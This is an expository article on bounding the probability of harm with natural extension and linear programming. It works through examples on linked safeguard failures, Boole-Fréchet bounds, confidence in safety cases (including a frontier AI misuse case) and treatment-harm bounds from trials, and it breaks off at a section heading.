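# Upper Probabilities of Harm by Natural Extension and Linear Programming

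## From partial assessments to a linear program

Natural extension is a rule from the theory of imprecise probabilities, in which an event may have a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. The rule starts from a few bounds that someone is prepared to defend, such as a failure rate of at most one in a thousand, and gives the tightest bounds they imply on the probability of another event. For a dangerous system, that event is usually harm, and the upper bound matters most because it is the highest probability of harm consistent with the starting bounds. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, this upper bound is the optimal value of a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems routinely.

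Ordinary probability theory needs a probability for every outcome, and even modest gaps in the data can make one unavailable. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, a course of lectures for a summer school in Munich, gives the example of eight blood samples. An expensive test sorts them into groups A, B, AB and O, and the observed frequencies give a probability for each group. A cheap test cannot tell A from B, so five samples come back as "A or B", one as AB and two as O. The probability that a person has group A or O is then 2/8 if all five ambiguous samples are B, 7/8 if all five are A, and possibly anything in between. Natural extension gives this whole range as the answer. Splitting the five samples evenly would give a single number, but nothing in the test supports that split.

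### Worlds, assessments and the credal set

A *world* is one complete way things could turn out, and exactly one of the listed worlds must be true. In a fictitious example, an operator watches a system for a month, and the three worlds are no incident, a minor incident, and harm. The operator logs a loss of 0 for no incident, 1 for a minor incident, and 10 for harm.

An *assessment* is a stated bound on the probability of an event or on the average of a quantity, possibly conditional on another event. A quantity is anything that has a numerical value in each world, such as the loss. Much of the literature calls a quantity a gamble and its average a prevision. The list of worlds and the assessments together form the *world model*.

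Every assessment can be written as "the average of $g$ is at most $b$". A lower bound on the average of $g$ is an upper bound on the average of $-g$, and an exact value is a lower and an upper bound at the same number. The probability of an event is the average of its indicator, which equals 1 in worlds where the event happens and 0 elsewhere. When B has positive probability, "A has probability at most $c$ given B" is equivalent to an upper bound of 0 on the average of a quantity $g$. This $g$ equals $1-c$ when A and B both happen, $-c$ when B happens without A, and 0 when B does not happen.

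The *credal set* is the set of all probability distributions that satisfy every assessment. Suppose the operator can vouch for a single fact, that the average loss is at most 0.05. Write $p_N$, $p_M$ and $p_H$ for the probabilities of no incident, a minor incident and harm. The credal set then contains every distribution with

$$p_M + 10\,p_H \le 0.05.$$

The set has three distributions as its corners: one that makes "no incident" certain, one with a 5% chance of a minor incident and no chance of harm, and one with a 0.5% chance of harm and no chance of a minor incident. Every other member is a mixture of these three.

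The *upper probability* of an event is the largest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and the lower probability is the smallest. Each determines the other, because the lower probability of an event is 1 minus the upper probability of its complement. *Natural extension* gives a new event or quantity the tightest bounds that the assessments imply, without assuming that failures are independent or favoring evenly spread distributions. For an event, those bounds are its lower and upper probabilities. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, calls this the least-committal extension, since any tighter bounds would amount to assessments that nobody has made. If some distribution in the credal set makes harm certain, the upper probability is 1, a *vacuous bound*, and the assessments don't limit the probability of harm.

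In the betting interpretation, the upper probability of harm is the lowest price at which someone who stands by the assessments should sell a ticket that pays 1 if harm occurs. If the assessments contradict one another, an opponent can bet against that person at the prices they imply and take the person's money in every world. The literature calls this *sure loss*.

### The primal program

Finding the upper probability means looking through the credal set for the distribution that is hardest on the system. Let there be $m$ assessments, the $i$-th of which caps the average of $g_i$ at $b_i$, and let $H$ be the set of worlds in which harm occurs. The *primal program* is

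$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_{\omega\in H} p(\omega)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\,g_i(\omega)\le b_i\ \ (i=1,\dots,m),\quad \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)=1,\quad p(\omega)\ge 0.$$

Each variable in the program is the probability of one world. Troffaes and Hable (2011), in *Robustness of Natural Extension*, write natural extension in this form for an arbitrary quantity in place of harm, which changes only the objective. A distribution that solves the program is a *worst-case distribution*.

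With one assessment and three worlds, the program is easy to solve by hand. Each unit of probability on harm uses up 10 units of the loss allowance. Probability on a minor incident also uses up allowance but adds nothing to the probability of harm, so the worst case has none of it. All of the 0.05 goes to harm, which gives $p_H = 0.05/10 = 0.005$ and leaves 0.995 for no incident. Quaeghebeur points out that the optimum of such a problem always occurs at a corner of the credal set, so one could also compare the three corners, where harm has probability 0, 0 and 0.005. The lower probability of harm is 0, so the operator's single assessment places the probability of harm between 0 and 0.005.

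### The dual program

A worst-case distribution proves that the assessments allow a probability of harm as high as 0.005, but not that this is the maximum, because a solver that stopped too early would also have produced a distribution. A second linear program, built from the same numbers, is used to prove that the probability can be no higher.

The idea is to construct, from the assessed quantities, a new quantity that is at least as large as the harm indicator in every world, and whose average the assessments cap. Attach a *multiplier* $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each assessment and add a constant $a$, which may have either sign. The *dual program* is

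$$\text{minimise}\ a+\sum_i \lambda_i b_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad a+\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\omega)\ \ge\ 1_H(\omega)\ \text{ for every world }\omega,\quad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

where $1_H(\omega)$ is 1 if harm occurs in $\omega$ and 0 if it does not. Now take any distribution $p$ in the credal set and any $a$ and $\lambda$ that meet the constraints, whether or not they are the best ones. Then

$$P(H)=\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,1_H(\omega)\ \le\ \sum_\omega p(\omega)\Big(a+\sum_i\lambda_i g_i(\omega)\Big)\ =\ a+\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,g_i(\omega)\ \le\ a+\sum_i\lambda_i b_i.$$

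The first inequality holds world by world because probabilities are nonnegative. The equality uses the fact that they sum to 1. The last inequality uses the assessments and requires nonnegative multipliers, because a negative multiplier would turn an upper bound into a lower bound.

The multipliers in this chain don't have to be optimal or come from a solver. Even if someone guessed them, $a+\sum_i\lambda_i b_i$ is a proven upper bound on the probability of harm as long as they pass the test in every world. The multipliers and the constant $a$ together are then a *dual certificate* of that bound. Someone who distrusts the software can verify the bound by checking one inequality per world and computing one sum.

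For the operator's single fact, the certificate is a multiplier of 0.1 on the loss and a constant of 0. One tenth of the loss is 0, 0.1 and 1 in the three worlds, and the harm indicator is 0, 0 and 1. The scaled loss is therefore at least as large as the indicator in every world, and the bound is $0.1\times 0.05=0.005$. A multiplier of 0.2 is also valid but gives a weaker bound of 0.01. A multiplier of 0.05 with the same constant gives no valid bound, because the scaled loss in the harm world is 0.5, below the required 1. The dual program with one assessment is Markov's inequality, the rule that a non-negative quantity with average $\mu$ reaches a level $t$ with probability at most $\mu/t$.

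Every certificate gives a bound that no distribution in the credal set can beat, so the dual minimum can never fall below the primal maximum. By a standard theorem of linear programming, the two are equal whenever the credal set is non-empty, so the best provable bound is the upper probability. The theorem also has a practical use. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, compared ways of solving many such programs in a row and found that an interior-point method that works on the primal and dual programs simultaneously did best. Part of the gain came from stopping early. At every stage the method has a distribution and a set of multipliers, and the true answer lies between their two values. These bounds are often enough to settle the question, which in their case was only the sign of the answer.

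The certificate is valid only for the worlds on its list. If some harms never reach the operator's log, the list needs a fourth world, harm with a recorded loss of 0. In that world the loss term is 0 whatever its multiplier, so the constant $a$ must be at least 1, and the bound rises from 0.005 to 1, which is vacuous. The assessment of average loss is still true, but it doesn't limit the probability of unrecorded harm.

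### A second assessment, and one that contradicts it

Suppose the operator also knows that the probability of an incident, minor or harmful, is at least 0.02. Alone, this assessment gives only the vacuous upper bound of 1 on the probability of harm, because it would hold even if harm were certain. Combined with the loss assessment, it lowers the upper probability of harm.

Evidence of more incidents lowers the upper bound on the probability of harm because the expected loss can be at most 0.05. Every incident has a loss of at least 1, so a 0.02 chance of an incident contributes at least 0.02 to the expected loss. That leaves at most 0.03, and harm has a loss 9 greater than a minor incident. Harm can therefore have probability at most $0.03/9$, or about 0.0033. The worst-case distribution has $p_H = 1/300$, $p_M = 1/60$ and $p_N = 0.98$, and it meets both assessments with equality.

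In standard form, the lower bound of 0.02 on the probability of an incident becomes an upper bound of $-0.02$ on the expectation of minus the incident indicator. The best certificate has a constant of 0 and a multiplier of 1/9 on each assessment, so the quantity to compare with the harm indicator is $(\text{loss} - \text{incident indicator})/9$.

| World | Loss | Incident indicator | (Loss − incident) / 9 | Harm indicator |
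|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor incident | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree exactly, so the probability of harm is one ninth of the difference between the average loss and the probability of an incident, whatever the distribution. The assessments cap that difference at $0.05-0.02=0.03$. Each multiplier also gives the amount by which the bound falls per unit of tightening in its assessment. If the operator could show that the average loss is at most 0.04, the bound would fall by $0.01/9$, about 0.0011. Raising the incident floor to 0.03 would lower it by the same amount. A floor of 0.005 or less would have no effect, since the earlier worst case already has a 0.005 chance of an incident.

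If we raise the floor to 0.06, the average loss must be at least 0.06, because each incident has a loss of at least 1. But the operator has also said that the average loss is at most 0.05, and no distribution satisfies both. The credal set is therefore empty, the primal program is infeasible, and the assessments incur *sure loss*.

A contradiction has a certificate too. Give each assessment a multiplier of 1, which produces the loss minus the incident indicator: 0, 0 and 9 in the three worlds. The assessments cap the average of this quantity at $0.05-0.06=-0.01$. A quantity that is never negative cannot have a negative average, so at least one of the assessments is false. In general, assessments incur sure loss exactly when some non-negative multipliers make

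$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\omega)\ >\ \sum_i\lambda_i b_i\quad\text{in every world }\omega.$$

The certificate shows which assessments clash, namely those with a positive multiplier. It is silent on which of them to give up.

One has to check for such a contradiction before trusting any bound. The old multipliers of 1/9 still meet every constraint of the dual program with the new floor, but they now give an upper bound of $-0.0011$ on the probability of harm. Larger equal multipliers give bounds as far below zero as one likes. Miranda notes that, in general, natural extension returns an infinite value for every quantity once the assessments incur sure loss, much as any statement follows from a contradiction in logic. With a floor of exactly 0.05, only one distribution satisfies the assessments. It has a 5% chance of a minor incident and no chance of harm, so the upper probability of harm is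 0, though rounding error in either figure could make the pair incur sure loss.

Assessments that don't contradict each other can still include a bound that is looser than the others imply. Suppose the operator adds to the original loss assessment a third party's estimate that harm has probability at most 0.02. The two are compatible, but the loss assessment already implies a bound of 0.005. *Coherence* is a stricter condition that rules this out by requiring natural extension to return every assessment unchanged. Here natural extension replaces 0.02 with 0.005, and the looser estimate gets a multiplier of 0 in the linear program for harm.

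Miranda gives a less obvious case, in which a contestant draws a ball from an urn and wins two prizes. The first pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. The second pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. The contestant puts the average of the first prize at no less than 5,000 and that of the second at between 4,000 and 6,000. These bounds do not contradict each other, but the ceiling of 6,000 is incoherent. Whatever the colour, the second prize is at most 10,000 minus the first, so its average is at most 5,000. The certificate for this bound needs its constant, which is 10,000, and has a multiplier of 1 on the first prize. Had he put the two averages at no less than 5,000 and 5,500, he would have incurred sure loss, because the two prizes together never exceed 10,000.

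The distinction matters less for safety than it may seem. If the assessments incur sure loss, the bound is worthless. Incoherence alone does not make the bound worse, since the program uses whichever assessment is tighter, though it may be a sign that whoever made the slack assessment had not thought through the others.

### Why a worst case needs few worlds

A realistic list may have millions of worlds, but with $m$ assessments, some worst-case distribution gives positive probability to at most $m+1$ of them. The operator's loss assessment alone led to a worst case with two worlds, and adding the incident floor led to one with three.

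The bound of $m+1$ worlds comes from counting constraints. The primal program that Nakharutai and colleagues write down has one constraint for each of the $m$ assessments, one for the total, and the requirement that no probability be negative. Suppose a worst-case distribution uses more than $m+1$ worlds. A shift of probability among those worlds that preserves the total and the averages of all $m$ assessed quantities must satisfy $m+1$ linear equations in more than $m+1$ unknowns, so a nonzero shift exists. A small enough shift in either direction keeps the distribution in the credal set. Neither direction can raise the probability of harm, which is already at its maximum, so the shift leaves it unchanged. The changes sum to zero, so some world loses probability, and we can continue the shift until some world's probability reaches 0. The new distribution uses fewer worlds and has the same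 probability of harm. Repeating this leaves at most $m+1$ worlds.

The word "some" is necessary because other worst cases may use more worlds. Suppose the harm world is split into harm by day and harm by night, each with a recorded loss of 10. Any division of the 0.005 between them is then a worst case, and some divisions use three worlds even though there is only one assessment. The argument shows that a worst case with few worlds exists, and solvers that move from corner to corner of the credal set will end on one.

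Because so few worlds matter in the worst case, a person can inspect it directly. Five assessments over a million worlds yield a worst case of six scenarios with six probabilities, and an engineer can check whether those six are physically believable. If one is absurd, that is usually a clue to an assessment that someone could make but has not. A solver can also start from a short list of worlds and add others only as needed, which makes very large problems tractable. The worst-case distribution is still not a forecast. It looks sparse and artificial because it comes from a search for the extreme.

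### Where the idea comes from

George Boole posed the problem in 1854 in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*, whose later chapters, including "General Method in Probabilities", deal with probability. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig trace the problem's history since then in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*. They say Boole assumed the given probabilities were consistent, and recognised that in general they would fix only upper and lower bounds on the probability of a new event. His most efficient method treated the probabilities of what are here called worlds as unknowns, wrote linear equations and inequalities for them, and eliminated the unknowns one by one.

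This is the primal program, solved by hand. Elimination has an advantage over modern software because it can keep the given probabilities as symbols and produce a formula. For instance, it can show that the probability of "A or B" lies between the larger of the two probabilities and their sum, where a linear programming solver would return two numbers for one particular case.

Bruno de Finetti reached the same mathematics through belief and betting, in two memoirs of 1931 and 1937. Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, states de Finetti's fundamental theorem as follows: an assessment of exact probabilities is coherent if and only if it extends to a full probability distribution over all the events in question. Albanese adds that in the finite case an algorithm can decide whether an assessment is coherent and, if it is not, produce the combination of bets that refutes it. That combination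 is the certificate of contradiction from the operator's example. Walley and colleagues use "fundamental theorem" for the companion result about a new event, whose possible probabilities fill an interval that linear programming can compute. The version Albanese states concerns whether the primal program has a solution, while the version in Walley and colleagues concerns its optimal value. De Finetti dealt in exact prices, so he did not need to separate avoiding sure loss from being coherent, a distinction that appears only when the assessments are themselves bounds.

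Theodore Hailperin made the link to linear programming explicit in 1965, when he showed that the best possible bounds in Boole's problem are the optimal values of linear programs. R-universe's *Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents an R function that takes constraints on the probabilities of some logical sentences and returns the bounds on the probability of another. It credits Hailperin's work of 1965 and 1996 for the equivalence with linear programming.

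Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, gave the theory the form that most of the later literature uses. Miranda traces the theory's main ideas to de Finetti and to a first detailed study by Peter Williams in 1975, who replaced exact prices with separate buying and selling prices. Walley developed the theory in much more detail, including general formulae for checking conditional assessments and drawing inferences from them. Like de Finetti, he took quantities as basic and treated events as a special case. This choice matters mathematically when assessments are bounds. In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of all events determine the average of every quantity, but two credal sets can agree on the upper and lower probabilities of every event and still give different bounds on an average loss.

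Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig later distinguished indirect methods, which search over unknown probabilities as Boole and Hailperin did, from direct methods, which search over weighted combinations of the assessments. They note that the two are dual formulations of one problem, and they find the direct methods simpler in theory and computation. For unconditional assessments on a short list of worlds, either method works, since the primal and dual programs give the same number. Direct methods have an advantage with conditional assessments, where the standard single program can give wrong answers if the conditioning event might have probability zero.

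## Three safeguards whose failures may be linked

Engineers often know how frequently each of a system's safeguards fails, but not how frequently several fail at once. A fictitious plant has three safeguards, A, B and C. Each fails with probability 0.01 when the plant needs it, and nobody has assessed how the failures are related. The safeguards may have nothing in common, or they may share a power supply.

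There are now eight worlds, one for each combination of working and failed safeguards. The definition of harm depends on how many working safeguards the plant needs to prevent an accident. If it needs one, harm occurs when all three fail. If it needs two, harm occurs when at least two fail, and if it needs all three, any failure causes harm. The assessments are the same in each case, and only the objective of the primal program changes. The table gives a worst-case distribution for each definition of harm, next to the distribution under independence.

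| Safeguards that fail | Independence | Worst case if harm needs all three | Worst case if harm needs two | Worst case if harm needs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970299 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.97 |
| A only | 0.009801 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B only | 0.009801 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C only | 0.009801 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| A and B only | 0.000099 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| A and C only | 0.000099 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
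| B and C only | 0.000099 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| All three | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of harm** | 0.000001, 0.000298 or 0.029701 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

If harm requires all three safeguards to fail, the worst case is that they always fail together, as they would if they shared a power supply that is down 1% of the time. The certificate is a multiplier of 1 on A's failure and 0 on the others, because all three cannot fail unless A does. Putting the 1 on B or C instead would also work.

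If two failures are enough to cause harm, the worst case never includes a third, because it would add no harm. The three failure probabilities add up to 0.03 and each harmful world has two failures, so the probability of harm in the worst case is 0.015. The certificate has a multiplier of 1/2 on each safeguard. It is valid because half the number of failures is at least 1 whenever two or more safeguards fail, and is never negative.

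If a single failure is enough to cause harm, no two safeguards fail together in the worst case, because a joint failure would not add to the probability of harm. The certificate has a multiplier of 1 on each safeguard, so the bound is the sum of the three failure probabilities, 0.03.

The effect of assuming independence therefore differs greatly among the three plants. The upper probability is 10,000 times the independent figure if harm requires all three failures, about 50 times if it requires two, and only 1% higher if it requires one. In the last plant, a shared power supply would reduce the probability of harm to 0.01. Independence can't be added to the list of assessments because it sets one unknown probability equal to a product of others, which is not a linear constraint.

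Redundancy also looks less effective without the independence assumption. Under independence, a fourth safeguard of the same quality lowers the probability that all fail to one in a hundred million. Without it, the upper probability stays at 0.01 however many such safeguards are added. Only a safeguard better than the best existing one, or evidence about joint failures, can lower it.

### An assessment of one pair

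Suppose engineers test A and B together and conclude that the probability of both failing is at most 0.0005. This is a modest claim, since independence would give 0.0001. By a common rule of thumb, about 6,000 joint tests without a double failure would support the bound at the 95% level.

The upper probability that all three fail falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, because all three cannot fail unless A and B do. For two or more failures the improvement is much smaller, from 0.015 to 0.0105. The proof is one inequality, which holds in every world:

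$$1_{\text{two or more fail}}\ \le\ 1_{C\text{ fails}}+1_{A\text{ and }B\text{ both fail}}.$$

If two or more safeguards fail, either C is among them or they are A and B, so the probability of this is at most $0.01+0.0005=0.0105$. The bound is attainable. Suppose only A and C fail with probability 0.005, only B and C with probability 0.005, only A and B with probability 0.0005, only A with probability 0.0045, and only B with probability 0.0045. Each safeguard then fails with probability 0.01, and two fail with probability 0.0105.

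The gain is small because C can still fail alongside either of the others. Adding a similar cap on A and C does not lower the bound further. B and C can still fail together with probability 0.0095, and each capped pair can add 0.0005, so the total is again 0.0105. Capping B and C at 0.0005 as well lowers the bound to 0.0015, the sum of the three caps. This matters when budgeting for joint tests on this plant, because testing a second pair does not lower the bound until the third is tested too.

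None of these caps lowers the bound of 0.03 for the plant in which any single failure is harmful, because the worst case for that plant already has no joint failures. Lowering the bound would require a lower limit on how often failures coincide.

### The general bounds of Boole and Fréchet

The three-safeguard results are instances of bounds that carry the names of Boole and the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For events with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and nothing known about how they are related,

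$$\max_i p_i\ \le\ P(\text{at least one})\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i p_i\Big),$$

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

Each of the four bounds is the optimal value of a linear program with one assessment per event. The upper bounds have the same certificates as in the plant example, with a multiplier of 1 on every event for the union and a multiplier of 1 on the least probable event for the intersection. The cap at 1 comes from a constant of 1 with all multipliers at 0. The lower bound for "at least one" holds because a union is at least as probable as any of its members. The lower bound for "all" comes from applying the union bound to the complements. The probability that some event does not occur is at most $\sum_i (1-p_i)$, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

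No bound can be tighter, because some arrangement of the events reaches each one. If a line of length 1 represents all the probability and each event is a stretch of it, laying the stretches end to end makes the union as large as possible. Starting them all from the left end makes the union as small as possible and the intersection as large as possible. Laying the complements end to end makes the intersection as small as possible.

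The plant that needs two safeguards is an intermediate case that neither formula covers. For "at least $k$ of $n$" failures, the obvious certificate bounds the probability by the sum of the individual probabilities divided by $k$, but this bound can be loose if one safeguard is much worse than the rest. Suppose C fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01. Half the sum is then 0.06, but any two failures must include A or B, so the probability is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. In general, for any $j$ below $k$, leaving out the $j$ worst safeguards and dividing the sum of the remaining probabilities by $k-j$ gives a valid bound. The smallest of these bounds, capped at 1, is the upper probability.

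### Pairwise information about many events

A floor on joint failures lowers the bound on a union, and there is a simple formula for how much. With equal weights, one of the upper bounds that Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2016), in *On Bounding the Union Probability Using Partial Weighted Information*, derive becomes

$$P(\text{at least one})\ \le\ \sum_i P(A_i)\ -\ \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i<j}P(A_i\cap A_j),$$

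where $N$ is the number of events. Its certificate is easy to check by hand. In a world where $m$ of the events occur, the right-hand side contributes $m-m(m-1)/N$. This is 0 when $m=0$, exactly 1 when $m=1$ or $m=N$, and greater than 1 in between. For the three safeguards, a floor of 0.0005 on every pair would lower the any-failure bound from 0.03 to 0.029, which is hardly worth the trouble. Pairwise information is useful for unions when the events overlap a lot.

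The formula does not give the sharpest bound that pairwise information allows. The full program does, but it has a variable for every combination of events, $2^N-1$ in all. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara later replaced that program, in *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, with one that has $((N-1)^3+N+3)/2$ variables. Each variable is the probability that two given events both occur and that exactly $k$ events occur in all. An earlier program of theirs is smaller, with $N^2-N+1$ variables, but it uses only the sum of each event's joint probabilities with the others.

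| Events | Full program | Pairwise program | Program with sums only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 36 | 21 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1,381 | 211 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 12,211 | 871 |

The smaller program no longer requires every world to have a nonnegative probability, only that certain sums of these probabilities be nonnegative. It therefore optimizes over a set that contains the credal set and may be larger. Its upper bound can be too high but never too low, which is the safer error for a bound on harm. Yang and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for up to five events and conjecture that it is exact for up to seven.

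They also tested it on systems of events whose true union probability they knew. These are some of the upper bounds:

| Events | Sum of probabilities | Pairwise program | Full program | Bound that adds triple information | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.110 | 0.7362 | 0.7359 | 0.6387 | 0.5051 |
| 10 | 2.749 | 0.9887 | 0.9831 | 0.6415 | 0.5261 |
| 15 | 1.262 | 0.5906 | not computed | 0.2157 | 0.1678 |

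The small program gives almost the same bounds as the full one where both are available. Both are limited mainly by the pairwise information they use. With ten events, this information lowers the upper bound only from a vacuous 1 to 0.98, while using sums of the probabilities that three events coincide lowers it to 0.64. Pairwise information gives much tighter lower bounds, but the upper bound is the one that matters for harm. For the fifteen events, the pairwise program gives a lower bound of 0.1646, within 2% of the true value.

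These test systems are unlike a set of good safeguards. Yang and colleagues assigned outcomes to events at random, and in the fifteen-event system the average event covers about half of the union. When failures are rare and seldom coincide, the sum of their probabilities is already close to the probability of their union, as it was in the plant.

### The sum of doubts in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its top claim rests on supporting claims, which rest on further claims and ultimately on evidence. If an assessor is 99% sure of each supporting claim, how sure should they be of the top one?

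Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method for building and judging such arguments, which they call Assurance 2.0. An early account, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), adds up the significance of the doubts about a claim and uses the total to calculate confidence. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) turns this into a formula. It defines doubt in a claim as the probability that the claim is false. Under its "sum of doubts" rule, the doubt in a parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the claims that support it, including a side-claim that states the conditions under which the step in the argument is valid.

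This is the any-failure bound, with supporting claims in place of safeguards. The parent claim holds if all its supports hold, so it can be false only in worlds where at least one support is false. A multiplier of 1 on each support proves the rule, which needs no assumption about how the supports are related. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the same rule by writing out the probability that at least one of two claims is false and dropping the overlap.

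The rule does need the assumption that the parent claim is true if every support holds. If we add a world in which every support holds but the parent claim is false, and make no assessment about that world, the upper probability that the parent is false rises to 1, as it did when harm could go unrecorded in the operator's log. Assurance 2.0 deals with this by requiring assessors to judge whether the argument is logically sound before they put any numbers on it.

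Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a rule that multiplies the confidences, which assumes independence. Their own example shows that this assumption can be doubtful. An argument that tasks on a computer cannot interfere with each other may split into separation in time and separation in memory, but the same operating system kernel may enforce both. When confidence in each claim is high, multiplying the confidences gives nearly the same result as subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1. With five subclaims and a side-claim, all at 0.99, both rules give 0.94. At 0.90, the product rule gives 0.53 and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 0.40.

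Large arguments are a problem for both the sum of doubts and the product of confidences. Suppose every claim rests on four others, and the lowest claims have confidence 0.99. The summed doubt is 0.04 one level up, then 0.16, then 0.64, and it passes 1 at the fourth level, where the product gives a confidence of about 0.08. Whatever the shape of the argument, the doubt at the top is the sum of all the doubts at the bottom. In the dual program, the certificates for the individual steps combine into one certificate with a multiplier of 1 on every piece of evidence.

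#### A test on a frontier AI system

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both rules to part of an argument about the misuse of an AI system for cyberattacks. The parent claim is that developers would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rests on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and the system goes offline within one day after that. Including the side-claims, there are seven numbers to assess.

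The seven confidence values are illustrative and range from 0.6 to 0.9. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of 0, while multiplying the confidences gives about 0.17. The 0 is a vacuous lower bound and not evidence against the system, because the seven values are consistent with any confidence in the conjunction from 0 up to 0.6, the smallest of them.

They then asked how high the seven numbers would have to be to give 95% confidence in the parent claim. If all seven are equal, each must be about 0.993 under either rule, because the seven doubts can total only about 0.05 with or without assuming independence. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve for any of the claims, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

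They wrongly list independence among the assumptions of the sum-of-doubts rule and say that the doubts add exactly if they are independent. The doubts add exactly if no two supporting claims can be false together. Under independence, the product of the claims' probabilities gives the exact answer, and the sum is a bound in every case. Their later worry that the three subclaims share a budget and a team is therefore a fair objection to the product but not to the sum. If a shared team makes the subclaims tend to be true or false together, the product is too pessimistic about this argument. For a plant with three redundant safeguards, the same kind of dependence would make the product of the failure probabilities far too optimistic.

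#### Why its authors no longer recommend it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, identify the sum of doubts with Fréchet's lower bound for an intersection and accept that it holds for correlated claims. But they no longer recommend it or the product for general use because, they argue, both give values that only fall as one moves up the argument and that barely depend on what the argument is.

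Their replacement starts from the reason an argument has several subclaims. Sometimes the parent needs all of them. Sometimes each rules out some of the ways in which the parent could be false, as when both testing and static analysis (automated inspection of the code) support the claim that a program has no unreachable code. In that case a concern survives only if both methods miss it, so the relevant event is "all fail" and no longer "any fails". For three subclaims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, their formulas give very different answers:

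| Reading of the subclaims | Assumption about how they are related | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent needs all | None (sum of doubts) | 0.55 |
| Parent needs all | Independent | 0.612 |
| Each rules out some concerns | None (largest confidence) | 0.90 |
| Each rules out some concerns | Independent | 0.997 |

The rows of the table come from two harm events at the plant, each with and without independence. Most of the disagreement about the sum of doubts is therefore about which event makes the parent claim false. The linear program can't settle that, but once the event is chosen, it shows how much assuming independence changes the doubt. In the last two rows the doubt is 0.1 without independence and 0.003 with it, so nearly all of the apparent strength comes from an assumption that is hard to check. Bloomfield and Rushby recognize this and suggest trying the alternatives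 when the correlation is unknown. For two subclaims at 49% each, independence gives 74%, while the true value could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

One way to handle doubt about independence is to multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in a side-claim. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, independence gives a combined confidence of 99.5%, and 90% confidence in the side-claim reduces this to 89.55%. If the side-claim is only about independence, this figure is too low, because testing alone gives 95% however the two methods are related.

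They also return to the seven-day claim and defend multiplying the probabilities of its subclaims. Each subclaim describes what happens after the previous step has succeeded. For example, staff can update the safety case only once someone has detected the attack. If the assessors' numbers are conditional in this way, the product follows from the chain rule of probability and needs no independence. With the three subclaims at 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, the confidence is 0.218, and multiplying by 0.8 for the remaining side-claim brings it back to 0.17 if that claim's truth does not depend on theirs. If the assessors instead gave the overall probability of each step, only adding the doubts is safe, and that gives a confidence of 0. The wording of the claims leaves the conditioning partly implicit, so the same three numbers could support either answer.

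## How many patients a treatment harms, bounded from trial data

Engineers can test two safeguards together to learn how often both fail, but doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Here, harm means that a patient who would survive without the treatment dies with it. Each patient in a trial either receives the treatment or does not, so the share of patients harmed stays unknown however large the trial is.

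In a fictitious trial, 70% of patients survive without the treatment and 75% survive with it. The trial assigned treatment at random, so both rates hold for the whole population, up to sampling error. There are four kinds of patient, depending on whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. These four kinds are the possible worlds for a patient picked at random. The table gives three distributions over these worlds that match both survival rates.

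| Kind of patient | Survives untreated | Survives treated | Least harm | Independence | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | yes | yes | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| Helped | no | yes | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| Harmed | yes | no | 0 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Dies either way | no | no | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0 |

The upper probability of harm is 0.25. Every harmed patient dies when treated, so a multiplier of 1 on death under treatment is a certificate, and the last column reaches the bound. The lower probability is 0, because the 70% who survive untreated may all be among the 75% who survive treated. With survival rates $s_0$ untreated and $s_1$ treated, the general range is

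$$\max(0,\ s_0-s_1)\ \le\ P(\text{harmed})\ \le\ \min(s_0,\ 1-s_1),$$

which is Fréchet's pair of bounds for the events "survives untreated" and "dies treated".

In all three columns, the share of patients the treatment helps is 5 percentage points larger than the share it harms. The trial data determine this difference, which is the average effect, but not the two shares themselves. A treatment that saves 30% of patients and kills 25% gives the same trial results as one that saves 5% and kills nobody.

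### Splitting the patients into groups

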